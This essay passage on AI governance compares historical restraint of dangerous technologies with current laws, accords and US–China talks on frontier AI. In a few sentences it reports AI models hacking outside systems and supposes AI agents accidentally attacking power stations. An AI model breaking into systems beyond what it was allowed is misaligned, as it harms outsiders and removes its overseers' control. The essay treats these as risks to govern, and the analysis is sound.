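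Carlsmith sees an advantage in relying on existing rivalries, since it doesn't require creating a powerful international body. But the arrangement looks "dangerously unstable" to him, partly because countries might learn to defend their projects against sabotage. A country that succeeded would then have the technology and less reason to fear its rivals.

Sabotage also requires rivals to find the project while they can still make it fail. Threatening to punish a country after it has built a superintelligence may achieve nothing, because that country might be too powerful to punish, or everyone might be dead. Without registered chips or inspectors, rivals would depend on spies and satellites, which are least reliable against small, well-hidden projects.

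They would also have to decide when to attack. AI companies usually improve their models gradually, so a rival may never see an obvious attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival waits for proof, it may act too late, but attacking early could start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre. With a treaty that published thresholds, both sides would at least know in advance which training runs could provoke an attack.

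## Have governments stopped determined developers of other technologies?

Governments have kept most countries and companies away from several dangerous technologies, in some cases for decades. They have seldom stopped a determined state, and nobody has forced a superpower to give up a weapon it wanted. Restraint has worked best where violators had little to gain and outsiders could see what the violators were doing.

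| | Benefit to a violator | Visibility | Who could do it | Enforcement | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Fairly high | States with enough industry | Inspections, sanctions, sometimes bombing | Since 1970 for most states, but not for four |
| Biological weapons | Small for most states | Very low | States, perhaps skilled groups | Almost none | Since 1975 for most states, but the Soviet Union never stopped |
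| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Modest | High, because scientists can measure them in the air | Chemical companies | Trade bans, national laws, aid | Since the late 1980s, with some cheating |
| Gene-edited babies | Small so far | Low until someone talks | Skilled fertility laboratories | National laws | Broken in 2018, with no known case since |

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project is the closest precedent for building first. In a 1985 article that Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, Rotblat recalled that he joined after convincing himself that only an Allied bomb, and a threat to retaliate with it, could stop the Germans from using one of their own. He never expected the Allies to use it, even against Germany.

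The rival German programme that the Allies feared did not progress far, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The Allies could not have been sure of that in 1941, so their fear was reasonable, but it was also hard to give up. Rotblat recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* that he doubted from the beginning whether his presence on the Allied project was justified, but stayed because he thought the Germans might find a shortcut. Almost no evidence can rule out a shortcut, and an AI developer could make the same argument about a rival's secret project.

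In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and he left the project. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason others gave for staying on the Manhattan Project was scientific curiosity: they wanted to see whether their calculations were right before debating the bomb's use. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how it would be used. This is one participant's impression, but it supports Joy's suspicion that momentum kept the project going.

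Security officials told Rotblat not to discuss his reasons, so he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure therefore had little chance of influencing colleagues, unlike Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Anyone who joins a dangerous project intending to leave if its justification disappears should ask whether they will be free to explain why they left.

Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. This led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb programme and Britain to restart its own. Stalin decided to copy the American process, and even the official American history of the project helped his engineers.

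The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up that quickly. But Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, badly overestimated the American lead. As late as 1948 he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

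The Manhattan Project went ahead on a mistaken estimate of Germany's progress, continued after Germany was no longer a rival, and helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, build its own bomb. None of this shows that the scientists were wrong to start. If Germany had been close to a bomb, building one first might have prevented something terrible.

### The Baruch Plan

Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could use a lead in AI to negotiate an international safety regime. It had a stronger negotiating position in 1946, when no other country had an atomic bomb, but it failed to get an agreement.

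That March, a group of experts led by Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority own all the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run every dangerous nuclear activity. They thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

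President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch made the plan harsher, demanding swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council vetoes on atomic matters. The Soviet Union would have to accept a survey of its resources at the start, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that the plan asked them to give up both immediately.

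The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, keep the veto, and punish violators under their own laws. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any international control, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

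This history is discouraging for anyone who wants a political halt to AI, but parts of it are more hopeful. Within a year of Hiroshima, the only country with atomic bombs was officially offering to give them up, which shows that a frightening technology can quickly make radical proposals respectable. Zaidi and Dafoe think a more equal balance of power might have made a bargain easier, because each side could have made similar concessions. The United States and China are much closer to equality in AI than the Americans and Soviets were in nuclear weapons in 1946. But inspections would still expose secrets, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from a single episode.

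### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments settled for less in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. According to Reuters' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026), the treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and commits them to steps towards phasing out their arsenals. Other members forgo nuclear weapons but keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

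India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq and Libya also ran secret programmes while they were members, but neither built a bomb.

Four more nuclear powers is still far fewer than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Many countries had little interest in the bomb, but some that wanted it stopped trying to get it. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on it for protection, to end their weapons programmes. So governments can sometimes stop a determined developer that depends on them. Isolation and sanctions did not stop North Korea, which was willing to endure them.

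Force has had mixed results. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since, and the inspectors cannot verify its stockpile of nearly weapons-grade uranium. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but it left outsiders knowing less about the programme. An attack on a data centre could similarly lead a government to expel inspectors and hide its remaining chips.

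### The secret Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The United States had already renounced them in 1969. It gave up little by doing so, because germs act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own troops, and because it had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially produced medicines and vaccines. Some of the scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

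The convention did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

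Pasechnik's defection supports MIRI's view that informants are valuable, but he came forward 14 years after the ban took effect. Inspectors should find it easier to detect large clusters of AI chips than secret work on germ weapons, which can use the same equipment as vaccine production. Secret research on better training methods would be much more like the Soviet programme, since it could take place in ordinary offices and have an innocent explanation.

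### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these agreements is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Chemists identified the danger in 1974, but companies resisted limits for years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the problem much harder to dismiss. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits and was well placed to sell substitutes.

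Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for alternatives. Every country eventually joined, and together they have phased out nearly 99% of these chemicals. MIRI's draft treaty includes similar trade restrictions and similar help for poorer members.

Some manufacturers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Scientists took about six years to notice and report the rise, but each extra tonne of CFCs does only a little damage, so there was still time to respond.

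### Gene-edited babies

Human germline editing changes genes in a way that future generations can inherit. In 2015 the organising committee of an international summit opposed using it to create babies until scientists had resolved safety questions and there was broad agreement to proceed, as Zou, Li and Tao (2025) recount in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. His small team had ignored the consensus, and the authorities reacted only after the twins were born.

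China's ban had rested on guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws. A court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 70 had clear policies against creating gene-edited babies and none allowed it. No other experiment is publicly known to have led to births, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*.

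Developers have had little incentive so far to abandon this restraint. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 19 disorders, that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year.

The demand could grow if editing made children taller or more intelligent. Some entrepreneurs want this, but many experts doubt it is feasible. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry suggested going abroad and said that, with good funding, implanting edited embryos might take only 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies have estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade of research. In the United States, the main legal barrier is a passage of about 100 words that Congress adds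 to its spending bills each year.

The entrepreneur Cathy Tie has made an argument similar to the one for building first. She told NPR (2025) that her company wanted to do this work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". She named the company Manhattan Project. It later became Manhattan Genomics and then closed, as did a competitor, Bootstrap Bio. The Center for Genetics and Society attributes the two closures to money and internal conflict. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Tie has since founded Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

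Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the group that organised the Berkeley conference, thinks AI will probably destroy the world and hopes a more intelligent generation could cope with it better. Yudkowsky and Soares also want enhanced humans to work on alignment. If that requires germline editing, their plan would need governments to relax restrictions on it while enforcing a halt on AI development.

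### Technologies people gave up

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, looks for people who gave up a valuable technology because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated, with rough estimates of what people gave up:

- Geoengineering, which would artificially cool the planet, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
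- Some countries' rejection of nuclear power cost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Not testing Covid-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

Even if these figures are several times too high, people don't build everything that would be valuable. But the examples are weaker evidence about determined developers, because most of the benefits would have gone to the public. No company could have kept more than a small share of the value of a cooler planet or an earlier end to the pandemic, whereas an AI company can sell a better model as soon as it is ready.

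The list also can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out most of the failures. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts searches for possible examples of restraint and investigates the promising ones, which is a sensible way to learn what makes restraint possible. The group lists CFCs, biological weapons and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases it has not investigated.

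Secret violations make a ban look more successful than it is, as they would have with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978. But people hear much more about technologies that somebody built than about those that everyone abandoned, which can make technological progress seem more inevitable than it is. It can also be hard to tell whether people abandoned a technology because it was dangerous or because it was unprofitable.

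### What carries over to AI

Advanced chips are scarce and traceable, which makes AI more like nuclear weapons than biological weapons. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little over time (nuclear inspectors treat eight kilograms as roughly enough), whereas the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year.

AI is also easier to steal than nuclear weapons. Soviet spies obtained American bomb secrets, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights can easily copy them and run them on chips they already own. Getting rid of a model is also harder than dismantling a warhead, because governments cannot recover every copy once thousands of people have downloaded it.

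The commercial pressure to develop AI is much greater than in any of these cases. The economic value of nuclear technology was still unclear when Baruch presented his plan, while AI is already a major industry. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that an AI company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, which makes it harder for politicians to support strict rules. Companies could keep selling existing AI during a halt, much as DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but they would lose the profits they expect from more capable systems.

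The danger of AI is also harder to see. Hiroshima and the ozone hole gave governments evidence that anyone could understand, but Zaidi and Dafoe describe AI's accident risks as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". Leaders who don't believe in those risks may want superintelligence as much as Stalin wanted the bomb.

AI differs from these technologies most in how much failure the world can survive. Most countries have kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the world has so far survived the four nuclear powers outside it. China strengthened its laws after He Jiankui's experiment and cracked down on illegal CFCs after scientists detected them. A single uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody able to make such corrections, so an AI halt would have to stop the most determined violators far more reliably than any of these agreements has.

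Governments might not need to hold back AI developers for as long as they have had to hold back nuclear programmes. Iraq and Libya each spent more than a decade trying to build a nuclear bomb without succeeding. Delaying a nuclear programme by a few years may only postpone the danger, but a similar delay for AI might give alignment researchers the time they need.

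## How has the political process dealt with AI so far?

As of December 2026, no government is known to have limited how capable an AI system its own companies may build. Promises and laws so far mostly commit companies to testing for risks and reporting on them. Politicians have acted much faster since April 2026 than before, which is evidence that they can respond, but AI has advanced even faster.

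### Calls to slow down or stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who incorporated xAI the same month. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

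Governments became more ambitious for a while. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models, the European Union hurried to adapt its AI Act, and governments met for an AI Safety Summit. President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. The letter may have helped, although the success of ChatGPT probably did more. Interest then faded. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and international meetings turned to investment and adoption.

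The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went further than the 2023 letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. This range of signatories makes the demand harder to dismiss as partisan, though few of them could stop development themselves.

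*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement from July, came from people much closer to the work. By the latest count, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the option to slow down in case progress got out of hand, but were not asking anyone to do so yet, as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

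This request was far more modest than a ban, and the signatories gave up little by making it. Still, more than a thousand people inside the industry thought a government effort was worth asking for, which counts somewhat against the view that politics is hopeless. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

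### What the public wants

Polls suggest most Americans would accept slower AI development in return for safety. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or thought nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so Gallup's result deserves more trust, but the two surveys are broadly consistent.

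Neither poll shows that people would vote for a halt. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Neither survey asked people to give up anything specific, such as a new medicine or a job in a data centre. People can also support a policy without caring enough to change their vote. Both polls predate the incidents of summer 2026, so opinion may have hardened since.

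### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

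1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that it will help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They should also prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
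4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is a sensible arrangement, and the AI Safety Index had found that outside audits, among other things, were missing. But a company could meet all four requirements while building superintelligence as fast as possible, because the Accord doesn't limit capabilities or set a point at which training must stop.

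The Accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal warnings are of little use if executives can ignore them, so the Accord's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the auditors and boards are truly independent.

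The promise has since become somewhat firmer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If companies miss the deadline, the government's response will be a better test of the Accord than the signing was.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

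The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier AI, did not sign the Paris Call. Neither did Google or Meta, which had both signed Trump's Accord six weeks earlier. The Call may still help the countries that signed it hear about incidents sooner.

### Laws in California and Europe

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on frontier AI, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut their models down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

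SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Renting the chips to train a model like Grok 4 would cost about $700 million, so the fine alone would hardly deter a company that wanted to break the rules. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, as may the chance that a violation would give evidence to people suing the company.

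The compute threshold also looks less suitable than it did in 2025. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ calculations, which suggests that the duties that apply to individual models may not cover some leading ones. To cover them, the legislature would need to lower the threshold or use a different measure.

The EU AI Act has stronger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a dangerous model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company from training the model elsewhere.

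European governments have also postponed other parts of the Act. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk category mostly covers particular uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, so the delay matters less for superintelligence than it might seem. But it shows that governments can weaken a law after passing it and before its requirements apply.

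| | Legal status | Limit on capabilities | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | None | No legal penalty |
| SB 53 | In force | None | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | None on training, but regulators can remove a model from the market | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
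| Bills in Congress | Proposed | Regulators could block dangerous models | Depends on the final law |

### Congress

For most of 2025, the federal government was more interested in preventing state AI rules than in writing its own. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trump administration officials spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Bullock says this changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities.

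In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly.

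On 23 July the two representatives introduced the part on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that going from a draft to a bill in seven weeks is fast for Congress on any subject.

By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The same week, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

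By early December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
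- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to outsiders from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The June draft would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of the three would, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. They also think the MONITOR Act's approval process would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, a president who says he opposes regulation has been informally running something like a licensing system. An informal system can act quickly, but the public has little way to check how officials decide, and the next administration could drop it without a vote.

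The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government control over the pace of development, which is also the aim of Amodei's proposed legislative principles. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, they would begin only in June 2028. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. Unless the regulator began work much sooner, it would be overseeing very different systems from those that prompted the law.

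### A lawsuit to halt development

Some campaigners have turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

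This lawsuit is the only direct attempt to get an enforceable halt from an existing American institution, since a court can bind a company without waiting for Congress. But the plaintiffs must persuade a judge to apply a general business law to a question of national importance, and any order would probably face years of appeals. Even a victory would stop only the American companies they sued, leaving Chinese developers free to catch up.

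The lawsuit may also discourage company leaders from warning the public. If their warnings become evidence against them, their lawyers will advise them to give fewer. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to disclose what they know about the risks, so that honesty is not a legal disadvantage.

### The United States and China

A political halt would need both the United States and China, whose governments began talking about AI risk again in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed regulation at a summit in May and planned further talks for September. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described the planned talks as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration.

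At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define "incident". The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), still called it AI.

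A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of AI agents attacked Chinese power stations by accident, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered it. A hotline would not slow development, and it would commit governments to much less than the inspections in MIRI's draft treaty. But governments that have never discussed an AI accident are unlikely to agree on inspections, so a hotline could be a useful first step.

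Trump soon made clear that he did not want to go much further. On 26 September, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to what he calls the hoaxes of global warming and Russian interference. Asked about working with China, he said he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). His science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

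Trump's own officials have continued a narrower kind of cooperation with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models. Nine days later, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

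Xi has been more encouraging, at least in public. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he called for AI to remain under human control at the Shenzhen talks. This is weak evidence that China would accept a halt, because a country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the leader, and Xi has not offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. An American proposal for mutual limits would test whether he means it, but Trump has shown no interest in making one.

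Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. This seems right for now, though each country's position depends partly on who is in office and what their advisers believe about the danger.

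### The United Nations

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That deadline is ambitious for any international agreement, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to hold countries to it. The United States, which has asked the G20 group of major economies not to govern AI, could veto any binding Security Council resolution.

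### Too slow, or held back?

So far, the record fits the view that politics is too slow. People who assumed in 2023 that governments would not stop frontier development in the next three years were right. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, and more than three and a half years later nobody has imposed one. Congress reacted unusually quickly when Anthropic announced Mythos, but it still had not passed a frontier AI law when Moonshot released an open-weight model of similar overall ability about seven months later.

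But companies helped make that prediction come true. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a year after OpenAI's chief executive asked the US Senate for a licensing system. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill, then said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had also lobbied to soften the EU AI Act. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group supporting candidates who favoured lighter rules.

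Lobbying has not always worked. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Companies have also disagreed about regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. Lobbying was only one reason for the veto of SB 1047, since Newsom had his own objections and some academics opposed the bill.

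Lobbying explains why the existing rules are weak better than it explains why development hasn't been halted. Even SB 1047 would have let companies keep building more capable models as long as they took reasonable care. Without any lobbying, the United States might now have stricter safety duties and perhaps a regulator with some experience, which would make it easier to slow development later. Slowing development would still require a president willing to do it and a deal with China.

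Trump's opposition is now the largest obstacle on the American side. His stated reason is that the United States must stay ahead of China, an idea technology companies have promoted in their lobbying. His term runs until January 2029, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to pass a law over his veto. A worse incident could still change his mind, since his administration's attitude shifted within months of Mythos.

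The second premise of the build-first argument is therefore fairly strong as a forecast for the next year or two, but much weaker as a claim that governments can't act. Legislatures were ready to pass rules that identifiable people then blocked or weakened. Companies that cite political failure as their reason for building can now affect whether that failure continues, by supporting or opposing the three proposals before Congress.

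## Are there positions between building first and stopping?

There are several positions between building first and stopping, and the heads of most leading developers now say they favour one of them. A developer can keep building but promise to slow down if its rivals do. Governments can limit how fast capabilities grow, or merge the competing projects into one. Society can also prepare for harm from AI, however fast the technology develops. Most of these options require less of governments than a halt does, but the ones people have tried so far have gained very little time.

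### Slowing down if rivals do

Under conditional restraint, a developer keeps building but commits to slow down if its rivals verifiably slow down too. Anthropic has said it expects it would do this. The arrangement can work even between developers who dislike each other.

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the developer choosing between the rows:

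| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by slowing down together. Now suppose each can see immediately what the other is doing, and can promise to slow down only if the other does:

| | Rival makes the same promise | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
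| Slow down if the rival does | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 1 | 1 |

A developer can no longer get 4 by racing while its rival holds back, because the rival would notice and race too. Compared with racing, making the promise leaves a developer no worse off if the rival races, and 2 points better off if the rival has made the same promise. Once both have made it, neither gains by breaking it. But if neither makes it, they can stay stuck in the race.

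All this depends on verification. A cheat gets 1 if caught in time and 4 otherwise. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating yields 4 − 3p on average. Keeping the promise yields 3, so cheating is the worse choice if p is more than one-third.

A developer also has to consider that its rival may never have intended to slow down. If p is the chance of catching a cheat and q is the chance that the rival is sincere, the promise is worth making when p × (1 + 2q) is greater than 1. If the chance of catching a cheat is 80%, there only has to be more than a one-in-eight chance that the rival is sincere. If it is 50%, the rival has to be more likely sincere than not. So rivals who distrust each other can still make a bargain if they can check on each other well enough.

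These payoffs are invented, and some real developers may have different ones. An actor who sees no danger in racing may prefer a race to mutual restraint, in which case verification won't help. Violations also have to be detected early, because if two companies are two months apart, discovering a violation after three months may be too late. And if each of several developers will hold back only if all the others do, the least willing one determines whether any of them hold back.

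### Amodei's three steps

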